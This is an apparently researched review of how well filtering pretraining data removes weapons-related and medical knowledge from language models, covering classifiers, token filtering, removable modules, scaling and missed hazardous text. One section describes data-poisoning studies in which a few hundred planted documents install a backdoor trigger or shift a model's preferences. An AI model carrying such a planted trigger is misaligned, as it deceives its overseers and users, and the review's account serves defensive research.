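Anthropic's filter covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) first compared six ways to recognise hazardous text. The method that used the least compute searched for names on a list of sensitive items. The one that used the most had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models, judge each document against a written description of harmful content. A simple classifier based on pairs of adjacent words and a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples fell in between. Another method compared two models, one of them specialised in harmful text, and flagged any document that the specialised model predicted much better than the other did.

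Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for scoring these methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless examples by answering ordinary science questions from MMLU, and a version of the same model without its usual refusals produced the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. They rated each method except the name search by its F1 score, which combines filter recall with precision (the share of flagged text that is harmful) and reaches 1 when both are perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the written description scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. The researchers used the small model because running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much.

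Chen and colleagues also tried adding a second check to the small model. One version removed documents that either the small model or the list of names flagged, and this brought no consistent improvement. The other used the small model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two steps. Going by the F1 scores, this should have been the better filter, but models trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the generated documents on which they had tested the classifiers, and that a prompt may be a poor way to convey what counts as harmful. A developer therefore can't rely on a good F1 score on generated documents. They discovered that the two-step filter did not work only by training models on its output, which is very expensive at frontier scale.

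For the main comparison, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples and the filtered model did not have to repeat text. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). They found no significant drop in general knowledge, in chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, or in predicting prose and code. Results in mathematics were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

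The post's headline figure is a reduction of 33% "relative", which needs some explaining. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, or about 9% of the original 33.7%. But Chen and colleagues count only the part above the 25% chance level:

share kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's lead over guessing was one third smaller than the unfiltered model's. Correcting for chance is sensible, but the lead is so small that minor errors can change the result substantially. If the two accuracies were each off by 0.4 points in opposite directions, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. Chen and colleagues also chose the threshold from a range of options using the same tests, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

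They say only that the models were "medium" in size, and give no parameter count, token budget or figure for how much text the filter removed. The experiment therefore can't be placed on a scale from small to frontier models, or used as a second point on a trend. They also left to future work how much of the missing knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning, and how much by putting information in the prompt.

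### Why one drop looks four times as large as the other

On the full set of multiple-choice questions, the filters of O'Brien and colleagues lowered accuracy by 11.6 and 12.9 points, and Anthropic's lowered it by 2.9. Applying Anthropic's formula to both experiments removes most of this roughly fourfold difference.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered | Drop in points | Lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
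| Chen and colleagues | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, Weak Filter, all questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 11.6 | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, Strong Filter, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 12.9 | 46% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, Weak Filter, options not shown together | 36.3% | 26.8% | 9.6 | 84% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, Strong Filter, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 11.9 | all |

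Anthropic's unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so no filter could have lowered its score by 12 points except by luck. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was 27.8 points above chance. They had put more scientific text than usual into midtraining to raise its WMDP score and give the filter something to remove. Anthropic also tested questions on several kinds of weapon, while O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology. A drop in points is therefore a poor way to compare filters between models, including between a small model and a large one.

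The last two rows come from the same models as the two above them, but the share lost roughly doubles, so the test format seems to matter more than which team ran the experiment. A filtered model can still rule out options by their length or wording when it sees them side by side. Chen and colleagues reported only multiple-choice accuracy, so 33% may be an underestimate of how much knowledge their filter removed.

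The breadth of the filter probably explains some of the remaining difference between the two results. O'Brien and colleagues removed about one document in twelve and accepted that many were harmless. Chen and colleagues wanted a threshold that would not hurt general performance, and they manually checked samples of the flagged text to confirm that it was harmful. A narrower filter is likely to miss more. But there is some evidence that breadth matters less than this suggests. For another model, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier in pretraining as well as in midtraining, which kept many documents that the blocklist alone would have removed. The model scored 35.3% on the 868 harder questions and 25.7% when the options were not shown together, almost the same as with the broader filters.

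An even narrower filter would be the most informative test for frontier developers, who are reluctant to lose good scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with such a filter, using a classifier threshold of 50% instead of about 1%, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. They left this model out of their table of scores, but they released it, so others can run the benchmark on it.

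### What a multiple-choice score leaves open

Both experiments used WMDP-related material to develop the filter as well as to test the model. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist from the collection of papers behind the WMDP questions, and Chen and colleagues judged their classifiers partly by whether they recognised answers to those questions. This is a fair way to find out whether removing the relevant text removes the knowledge. But the drop on WMDP may be larger than the drop on equally dangerous subjects that the papers don't cover, and a real attacker has no reason to ask only about subjects in the benchmark.

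A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows that a score can change for reasons other than knowledge. They thought that teaching a model false biology might protect it even better than leaving it ignorant, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers with wrong facts and mixed these into midtraining. The WMDP score went up in several tests, although the false facts can't have taught the model true ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the added text made the model more familiar with biology vocabulary, which helped it guess from the way the options were written.

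The same problem could distort any attempt to measure filtering's effect up to frontier scale. Three larger open-weight models, the biggest with tens of billions of parameters or more, scored between 50% and 55% on the biology part of WMDP when they saw only the answer options. Some of that must be knowledge, since a model that has trained on virology can often spot the one true statement among four. This would also explain why filtering lowered scores most on the questions these models had answered from the options alone. But some of it is test-taking skill, which seems likely to improve with more parameters and tokens. A filtered frontier model could then score far above the 25% expected from chance without having learned anything from hazardous text. Anyone who plots multiple-choice scores against model size might wrongly conclude that the filter had let hazardous text through. The format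 that hides the other options should be less vulnerable to this problem, and measuring loss on held-out hazardous text doesn't involve answer options.

The opposite error is also possible, because WMDP mostly asks for facts that appear in papers, and a model that lacks those facts can still work some of them out. One reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a capable model might reconstruct missing knowledge from general chemistry and physics if asked indirectly, and that only a model too weak to be useful could not. Neither experiment tested this. A model with 6.9 billion parameters that gets fewer than half of its MMLU questions right would probably fail at such reconstruction with or without filtering, so a small run could not have settled the matter. The objection applies most to frontier models, which are the ones developers would most want to filter.

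## How the effect of filtering changes as models and data grow together

An experiment at one model size can't show how filtering's effect changes with model size. Two studies from 2026 trained filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, and both found that the gap between them widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering gets more effective with scale. This is true relative to unfiltered models, but the filtered models in both studies still got better at the subject that was filtered out as they grew.

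### Filtering words instead of whole documents

Rathi and Radford used medicine as their stand-in domain, including symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology and virology, but not public health, psychology or non-medical biochemistry. They trained compute-optimal models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. In early tests, even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical benchmarks when trained on ordinary web text, which would have left little medical ability for a filter to remove.

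O'Brien et al. and Chen et al. kept or dropped whole documents, which is a crude way to remove medical content. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so a filter strict enough to catch every medical sentence would delete most of the corpus. Document filters also discard non-medical text. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

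They therefore tried to filter individual tokens. This requires labelling each token in context, since "virus" may be a term from virology or from computer security. They produced the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B model that responded to medical text, and marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly. They also marked neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, to catch whole phrases. Labelling the entire corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier on a sample of the labels.

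They compared three kinds of filtered model with an unfiltered baseline:

- Document filtering drops every document that the classifier judges to be medical.
- Loss masking leaves the text intact, but the training algorithm ignores the model's predictions of medical tokens when it updates the weights. The model sees these tokens as context and never practises predicting them.
- Token removal does the same and also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees the word.

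Filtering tokens was more precise than filtering documents. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and varied the strictness of both filters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same increase in loss on medical papers, token filtering raised the loss on biology papers less than document filtering did.

In models of up to 521 million parameters, loss masking was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training instead of at the beginning. Filtering only the midtraining data should therefore have a much smaller effect than filtering from the start.

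### Turning a gap in loss into a multiple of compute

Differences in loss are hard to compare between model sizes, because each further reduction takes more computation than the last. To convert loss into a compute slowdown, Rathi and Radford plot the unfiltered models' loss on medical papers against the computation used to train them, with both axes logarithmic. The relationship is roughly a power law, which appears as a straight line on such a plot:

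L = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training computation, and A and α are positive constants that describe the baseline's line. Suppose a filtered model trained with computation C_f has a medical loss of L_f. Reading the line backwards gives the computation at which an unfiltered model would have had the same loss:

C_b = (A / L_f)^(1/α)

The compute slowdown is S = C_f / C_b, where C_f is the compute used to train the filtered model and C_b is the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. If S is 30, the unfiltered model needs only a thirtieth of the compute.

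At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30× for document filtering and about 7000× for token removal. Fairly ordinary differences in loss can produce such large multiples. Suppose, for illustration, that ten times the compute lowers the unfiltered model's loss by 10%. A 30× slowdown would then mean a loss 17% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7000× slowdown would mean one 50% higher.

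The 7000× figure also depends on the low-compute end of the baseline's line. The largest run took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Dividing by 7000 gives 5.7 × 10¹⁶, enough to train a compute-optimal model of about 22 million parameters. But the smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters and took only about 890 times less computation than the largest. The figure must therefore rely on a smaller run or on extending the line below the main series. Rathi and Radford list settings for a 13-million-parameter model, which may be that smaller run. The 30× figure is safer because it corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, well inside the range of the main series.

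The measure probably also exaggerates the advantage of token removal. A model trained that way is never trained to predict medical words, and the test consists largely of predicting those words because the test papers had been stripped of unrelated tokens. A high loss may mean that the model lacks medical knowledge, or only that it has learned to predict other words.

Exams are a fairer way to compare token filtering with document filtering, and the two methods' effects seem closer there. Both left the 1.8-billion-parameter models near chance on two medical exams, though token filtering lowered scores further on one of them and on the medical part of MMLU. Token filtering also slightly lowered biology scores, but neither method noticeably affected scores in other sciences or the humanities.

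The methods differed more clearly in written answers. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but attributed the illness to *Salmonella* and other wrong organisms. The loss-masked model attributed it to bullying and social media, and the token-removal model described it as a problem of cell division. Token filtering clearly removes more than document filtering, but the ratio of 7000 to 30 is a poor measure of the difference.

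Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from pretraining data made a model easier to train to refuse medical questions, although a model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognising them. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it has not.

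Larger slowdowns have been reported, but they are harder to interpret. Manifund's *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, a funding proposal, reports a slowdown of about 250,000× on medicine for a 1.2-billion-parameter model after its developers disabled the parts that specialised in medicine. If the training was compute-optimal, a baseline model that matched it on medicine would have only two or three million parameters. A model that small can barely write sentences, so the slowdown can't reflect lost medical knowledge alone.

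### Removable modules instead of separate filtered models

Roland and colleagues propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) as a cheaper alternative to training several filtered models. For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a module, which is a small group of artificial neurons, to every layer of the network. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code.

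GRAM needs a label on each batch of training text. On a virology batch, the virology module and the rest of the network, called the core, make predictions together. The training algorithm always updates the module but updates the core only about half the time, so knowledge of virology collects mainly in the module. On ordinary text, the algorithm always updates the core. A fifth of the time, it also switches on and updates a randomly chosen module, so the core learns to work with or without modules. After training, a developer can delete the virology module to get a model without virology.

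Never updating the core on sensitive text would isolate the knowledge better, but in a smaller test on children's stories, this made the model worse at both ordinary stories and the topics it was supposed to keep.

Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations of subjects. The modules work together reasonably well. The 800-million-parameter model predicted virology papers about as well with all four modules on as with only the virology module on. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will.

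Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes. At each size, the amount of sensitive text equaled 1% of the amount of ordinary text, split about evenly between the four subjects. All the models in this comparison kept virology and lacked the other three subjects.

Their measure is the compute ratio. They recorded the unfiltered model's loss about 100 times during training, fitted a curve to it, and found the point at which it matched the filtered model's final loss. A ratio of 0.5 means that the filtered model does as well as an unfiltered model of the same size did halfway through its training. The ideal is 0 for a forgotten subject and at least 1 for everything else. Roland and colleagues published these ratios:

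| Parameters | Filtering: ordinary text | Filtering: virology (kept) | Filtering: forgotten subjects | GRAM: forgotten subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.665 | 0.704 |
| 100 million | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.581 | 0.599 |
| 200 million | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.540 | 0.567 |
| 400 million | 0.937 | 0.885 | 0.500 | 0.517 |
| 800 million | 0.991 | 0.907 | 0.491 | 0.494 |
| 2 billion | 0.969 | 0.962 | 0.427 | 0.434 |
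| 5 billion | 0.977 | 1.006 | 0.419 | 0.420 |

The ratio for the forgotten subjects fell at every step, while the ratio for ordinary text stayed above 0.9. GRAM matched filtering almost exactly in the larger models. Roland and colleagues changed one detail of the training procedure at 5 billion parameters, but this probably doesn't explain the trend, because the same change at 200 million parameters moved GRAM's ratio for the forgotten subjects by only 0.01.

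The averages hide large differences between subjects. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity, which average to the 0.49 in the table. So without its cybersecurity module, the model still predicted security papers as well as the unfiltered model had three quarters of the way through training. The scaling results give only the average, so the fall from 0.665 to 0.419 may have happened in all three subjects or mostly in one. (Their blog post describes the widening gap as one in virology, but these models kept virology, and the numbers match the other three subjects.)

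A ratio of 0.419 means a 2.4× slowdown, far below the 30× that Rathi and Radford measured for document filtering in a smaller model. One reason is that the two teams use different baselines. Rathi and Radford match the filtered model to a smaller unfiltered model that has finished training, while Roland and colleagues match it to an unfiltered model of the same size partway through training. A small model that finishes training uses compute more efficiently than a large model stopped early, so Rathi and Radford's method produces larger slowdowns.

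The amount of text targeted for filtering probably matters more. Medicine made up a large part of Rathi and Radford's corpus, whereas each of Roland and colleagues' sensitive subjects was about 0.25% of the training text. Filtering therefore had less effect in the second study because the unfiltered models had less sensitive text to learn from. Text that would help someone build a weapon is also likely to be a small share of a frontier corpus, so Roland and colleagues' more modest result is more relevant in this respect.

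### The gap can widen while the filtered model improves

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the filtered models' medical loss also followed a power law, but with a flatter line:

L = B × C^(−β), with β smaller than α

Putting this loss into the formula for C_b gives the amount of computation at which an unfiltered model would do equally well, and from that the slowdown:

C_b = (A/B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

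S = C / C_b = (B/A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

Because β is smaller than α, the slowdown S grows with C, and in this sense filtering gets more effective with scale. But as long as β is above zero, C_b grows too, so the filtered model keeps getting better at medicine. Suppose, as an invented example, that β is half of α. Using a hundred times more computation then makes the slowdown ten times larger, but the filtered model also becomes as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with ten times the computation of the one it matched before.

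(The filtered model would need more than S times its own computation to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size, because its line is flatter. The multiple is S^(α/β). In the invented example, a slowdown of 30 would mean 900 times as much computation.)

Roland and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own results. Their larger models are still better, in absolute terms, at the forgotten subjects. Between their smallest and largest models, training computation grew about 10,000-fold, while the slowdown from filtering grew only from 1.5 to 2.4. Nearly all of the extra computation therefore improved the filtered model's performance on subjects it had never been trained on.

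A worked example shows what the multiples would mean for a frontier model. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations and suppose that filtering causes the same 7000× slowdown as token removal did at 1.8 billion parameters:

10²⁶ / 7000 ≈ 1.4 × 10²²

On the forget domain, the filtered model would do about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10²² operations. That is close to the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues, which took about 2.3 × 10²² and scored 52.8% on the biology part of WMDP. With the 30× slowdown of document filtering, the result is very different:

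10²⁶ / 30 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about 140 times the compute of O'Brien and colleagues' run and slightly more than that of Kimi K2. The example illustrates the measure and is not a forecast. Rathi and Radford did not measure either multiple on weapons-related text or in a model above 1.8 billion parameters, and in their results the slowdown changes with model size.

A filtered frontier model with the same loss on the forget domain as a smaller unfiltered model would still be far better at reasoning, writing code and using documents, so it could be more useful to an attacker.

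### Why the gap widens, and what could reverse it

Roland and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the trend. A small model is still learning grammar, common words and the usual shape of a scientific paper. It can learn these from any text, so a filtered model loses little. A larger model already has the basics, and more of its remaining improvement on nuclear physics papers comes from learning nuclear physics, which a filtered model has much less opportunity to do.

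If this is right, the effect of a filter should depend on how much a model can learn about the filtered subject from the remaining text, which is consistent with the differences between subjects. Ordinary text in the GRAM experiments included other programming languages but no Lisp, and filtering reduced performance most on Lisp. In the experiment on children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines had a compute ratio of 0.64 on them. A model trained without stories about bygone eras reached 0.90 on those, presumably because it learned most of what it needed from other stories. Dangerous biology overlaps heavily with ordinary biology, so the effect of filtering it may be closer to the result for bygone eras than to the result for Lisp.

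The design of the scaling experiment may also have contributed to the widening gap. Sensitive text was a fixed share of the data, so the unfiltered model saw about 2.4 million tokens on each subject at the smallest size and about 250 million at the largest, while the filtered model saw none at any size. A real developer could not keep adding sensitive text at this rate indefinitely, because only so many papers exist on any given pathogen. Past some point, a longer run would mostly add ordinary text or repeat the same papers. The unfiltered model would then gain less from its access to sensitive text, while the filtered model went on learning related science. The gap could stop widening or even narrow, though neither study tested this.

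Both studies also trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so they don't show how filtering affects heavily overtrained models. The protein-model study gives some reason to think filtering still works in longer runs, but only for a filter with nearly perfect labels.

Overtraining also makes the slowdown harder to measure. Training Qwen3-8B took about as much compute as training a compute-optimal model with 120 billion parameters would have. The 8-billion-parameter model should do worse on medical text than that larger model even if neither is filtered. Comparing a filtered Qwen3-8B with a line drawn through compute-optimal models would therefore show a slowdown that the filter didn't cause. The right comparison is an unfiltered model of the same size and token budget.

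Another unknown is how much useful knowledge a frontier model would lose if its training data were strictly filtered. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, stricter filters gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, because larger models could learn enough from the remaining text. However, their largest model had 521 million parameters, and the stricter filters still raised the loss on other subjects. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters meant to raise the quality of training text, and finds that not filtering can work best when computation is plentiful and text is scarce. By analogy, the harmless text that a hazard filter discards may be more valuable at frontier scale than in small experiments.

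Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. They call this "U-shaped" scaling, where filtering would get more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few it finds with a search tool. A smooth trend in small models would give little warning of this, because none of them could learn from so few examples. Rathi and Radford call for experiments beyond 7 billion parameters.

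Labelling the data may also get harder. Rathi and Radford got their labels from Gemma 2 9B and Claude Sonnet 4, both far more capable than the models they were training. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. It might not need one to recognise a virology paper, but some text improves a dangerous capability without looking dangerous, and an older model may be worse at spotting that text than the new model is at learning from it.

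Even if the trend reversed, Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful. A model that has to work out missing knowledge would probably need to reason at length before answering, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to notice a dangerous request. This helps only where the company runs the model itself and can read the reasoning.

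## What a model still learns from the text a filter leaves in

Every filter misses some hazardous pages, which stay in the training data. These pages did little harm in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, where the filtered models still scored at about chance when they could not compare the answer options. A frontier developer with an equally good filter would miss far more text, and its model would learn more from each page. A capable model might also work out a hazardous fact from pages that are harmless on their own, and a filter that looks for hazardous pages can't prevent that.

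### How much text gets through

The amount of hazardous text left in the training data is a simple product:

missed tokens = D × h × (1 − R)

D is the token budget, h is the share of the text that is hazardous before filtering, and R is the filter's recall. The table assumes that h is 0.1%.

| Filter recall | 550 billion tokens (O'Brien and colleagues) | 15.6 trillion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 36 trillion (Qwen3-8B) |
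|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 11 million | 312 million | 720 million |
| 99% | 5.5 million | 156 million | 360 million |
| 99.9% | 0.55 million | 15.6 million | 36 million |

At 99% recall, a filter would leave 360 million hazardous tokens in the longest run, which has 36 trillion tokens. That is more than the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the filtered-out knowledge by fine-tuning. The danger is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the missed text would be scattered through the run at a rate of one token in 100,000, while their fine-tuning text came all at once, after pretraining, and from the most relevant papers. Still, a developer who wanted to miss no more than 5.5 million tokens in that run would need a recall of 99.985%, which means missing about one hazardous token in 6,500. The blocklist O'Brien and colleagues used missed one hazardous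 document in 50 on its test set.

The formula assumes that hazardous text grows in proportion to the rest of the corpus, but in practice the supply is finite. If a developer has already collected everything on a subject in the first 5 trillion tokens, extending the corpus to 36 trillion leaves the number of hazardous tokens the filter missed unchanged and cuts their share of the corpus to about a seventh of what it was.

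But developers with large budgets often repeat data or have a model rewrite it, and both push the number up again. Let H be the number of distinct hazardous tokens, E the number of passes over the data, and V the number of rewritten versions of each page. If nobody filters the rewritten versions,

missed tokens = H × (1 − R) × E × (1 + V)

If a corpus held 5 billion hazardous tokens and a filter caught 99% of them, 50 million distinct tokens would get through. The model would train on 150 million hazardous tokens over three passes, or 750 million if the data also included four rewritten versions of each page.

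Deduplication, which removes repeated pages, has the opposite effect. It is especially useful against pages the filter misses, because a filter classifies identical copies the same way, so if it misses a page that forty websites have copied, it misses all forty copies.

### When a fixed number of documents is enough

As the corpus grows, the number of tokens a filter misses can rise even if their share of the corpus stays the same or falls, so it matters whether the number or the share determines what a model learns. The most striking evidence that the number matters comes from research on data poisoning, where an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour.

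*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three copies of each configuration, for a total of 72 models.

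The trigger failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The planted text was therefore more than 20 times as diluted for the largest model but had about the same effect. A different trigger, which made a model switch from English to German, gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues varied the planted share between 0.1% and 5%, the number of planted examples the model had seen still predicted whether the trigger worked.

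If models could learn weapons knowledge from as few tokens as the trigger needed, a filter with 99% recall would leave in more than enough to teach it. Such a filter leaves 13 times that many hazardous tokens in a run of 550 billion tokens, and more than 850 times that many in a run of 36 trillion. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) infer from the poisoning result that larger models will need increasingly accurate classifiers to get the same protection. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

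The result for triggers may not apply to the hazardous pages a filter misses, because a trigger is a very unusual thing to learn. The model learns the same association from all 250 documents, and it never learns a different response to the trigger phrase because ordinary text doesn't contain it. The response requires no skill. A body of knowledge, by contrast, consists of thousands of separate facts and methods, and a missed page may be the only one that mentions a particular fact. The attacker also writes planted documents to be as effective as possible, whereas the pages a filter misses probably often mention the subject only in passing. Souly and colleagues say that future work should find out whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

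However, a model that already knows ordinary biology might need fewer examples to learn a fact about a pathogen than to learn a trigger phrase. The fact is connected to much of that biology, while the trigger phrase is unrelated to anything else the model knows.

The main comparison also doesn't prove that the share is irrelevant. The larger models were trained on more clean text too. If larger models learn more from each document, and extra clean text weakens what they learn, the two effects could roughly cancel. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility. Their runs with half and double the usual amount of text are evidence against it, but those runs cover only a fourfold range of token budgets.

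### For facts, the share and the size of the model seem to matter more

Memorisation experiments come closer to what a filter has to prevent. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) studied when models memorise private or copyrighted text. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with and without the same set of inserted texts, including passages, biographies and exam questions. They inserted each text between one and 256 times, for a total of about 80 million tokens. This design separates the effect of parameter count from that of token count, unlike the filtering experiments on text.

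When a text appeared the same number of times, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised it less than models trained on 100 billion. At the same token budget, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one and needed fewer repetitions to do so. So a longer run appears to weaken the effect of whatever a filter misses, as long as the number of missed pages stays the same, while a larger model appears to learn more from it.

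In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a single copy of an exam question measurably raised accuracy on that question in three of the tests. But learning the inserted questions mostly didn't help with other questions from the same exam, and sometimes made the models worse at them. This is reassuring for filtering because it suggests that a page the filter misses mostly teaches the model what is on that page and does not restore the rest of the subject.

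Memorisation also depended on timing. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. Inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run. A page the filter misses in midtraining is therefore probably worse than one it misses at the start. This can be consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works much better from the beginning than from partway through. Their late filter let through all the medical text in the early part of the run, which is enough to teach general medical competence, and a model may keep that competence while it forgets particular sentences.

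*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of when a model fails to learn rare facts. The researchers trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then asked for details such as a person's birthplace or employer. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the mix, the models learned almost nothing about them. Long training barely helped, and a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Slightly above that threshold, accuracy rose quickly.

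Their explanation is that a model has limited room to store information and fills it with whatever reduces its average loss most. A fact that comes up rarely reduces the loss very little, so common patterns in web text take its place. A larger model has already stored most of the common patterns and has room for rarer facts. The lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should then fall as a power of the number of parameters N:

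minimum frequency ∝ 1 / N^k

In their experiments, k was about 1.15, close to the 1.28 their theory predicted. At that exponent, ten times as many parameters would let a model learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in three families of released models, though the slope differed between families. For these models, they used the popularity of Wikipedia articles to estimate how often facts appeared in training.

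This result could be a serious problem for filters. A filter with 99% recall that misses pages at random makes every hazardous fact 100 times rarer. With k at 1.15, a model about 55 times larger can learn facts 100 times rarer. Llama 3.1 405B is 59 times larger than the 7-billion-parameter model of O'Brien and colleagues, so a filtered model of its size could learn about the same hazardous facts from the missed pages alone as a 7-billion-parameter model learns from unfiltered data. This calculation extrapolates an exponent measured on invented biographies well beyond its range, and assumes both models train long enough to use their capacity. But it shows how filtering could work well in every small experiment and then fail at a larger size, the reversal that Rathi and Radford warn about.

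The same theory is less worrying for small models with very large token budgets. It says that learning a fact depends on how common the fact is in the training text, which a longer run with the same mixture doesn't change. Under the table's assumptions, Qwen3-8B would see 65 times as many tokens the filter missed as O'Brien and colleagues' model, but at the same concentration and with only slightly more capacity to store them.

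Two other results from Gu and colleagues show why average recall can be misleading. Discarding some of the biographies, so that the rest were repeated more often, could increase the total number of facts learned. A filter's misses may therefore be more dangerous when they are concentrated on one topic than when the same number are spread over many. A filter that catches 99% of virology text overall but only 60% of the text on one virus leaves that text fairly common in the training data. Gu and colleagues also added condensed versions of Wikipedia biographies to the training mixture, which raised the number of facts learned by up to 20 times because each fact took fewer tokens and came up more often. A company that uses a model to turn web pages into summaries and question-and-answer pairs could accidentally condense the pages its filter missed in the same way.

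The kind of page a filter misses may also matter. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews earlier findings that models absorb more from a source when the rest of their training data supports it. These findings suggest that a textbook chapter might teach a model more than an unreliable forum post of the same length.

Preferences respond differently from facts to text that a filter misses. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested planted discussion posts that favoured one of two names. When the posts made up 0.1% of the tokens, a 65-million-parameter base model preferred that name 18.6 percentage points more often. At 0.001%, the share that a 99% filter leaves in the table above, the increase was 3 points. The effect showed no sharp threshold at these shares and stayed roughly stable in base models up to 1.3 billion parameters.

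### What happens to a filter when its labels are wrong

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of misses by randomly flipping some of their filter's token labels, so that it let some medical tokens through and removed some harmless ones. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The first few percentage points of error removed most of the compute slowdown, and further errors made less and less difference.

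Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its labels would raise that to about 19%. The large slowdowns they reported for token filtering came from this imperfect classifier, so filtering doesn't require perfect labels. A developer can also make up for a weak classifier by removing anything that looks even slightly suspicious, though this removes more harmless text too.

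Random flips are an imperfect test, however, because they leave isolated medical words in otherwise filtered passages, whereas a real filter tends to miss whole passages of a particular kind, such as those in an uncommon language or an unusual format. A model probably learns more from a coherent passage than from the same number of scattered words, but it can still learn from enough fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English web pages with occasional French phrases, could produce some basic French.

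They also tested labels from a weaker model, which a frontier developer may have to rely on. They had a small classifier label the text and trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier became more accurate than the small one when both labelled individual tokens, but less accurate when both labelled whole documents. Token filtering may therefore be easier than document filtering to keep working as models improve.

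Roland and colleagues tested a much cruder failure by leaving half of the training data unlabelled, so that a filter would treat any sensitive text in that half as ordinary text. At 800 million parameters, the filtered model reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the forgotten subjects (1 would mean that filtering had no effect), compared with 0.49 with complete labels in their scaling experiment. The two set-ups differ slightly, but missing half of the sensitive text undid roughly 70% of the effect of complete filtering. A model learns more from the first texts it sees on a subject than from later ones, so a filter has to catch most of the texts on that subject before it has much effect.

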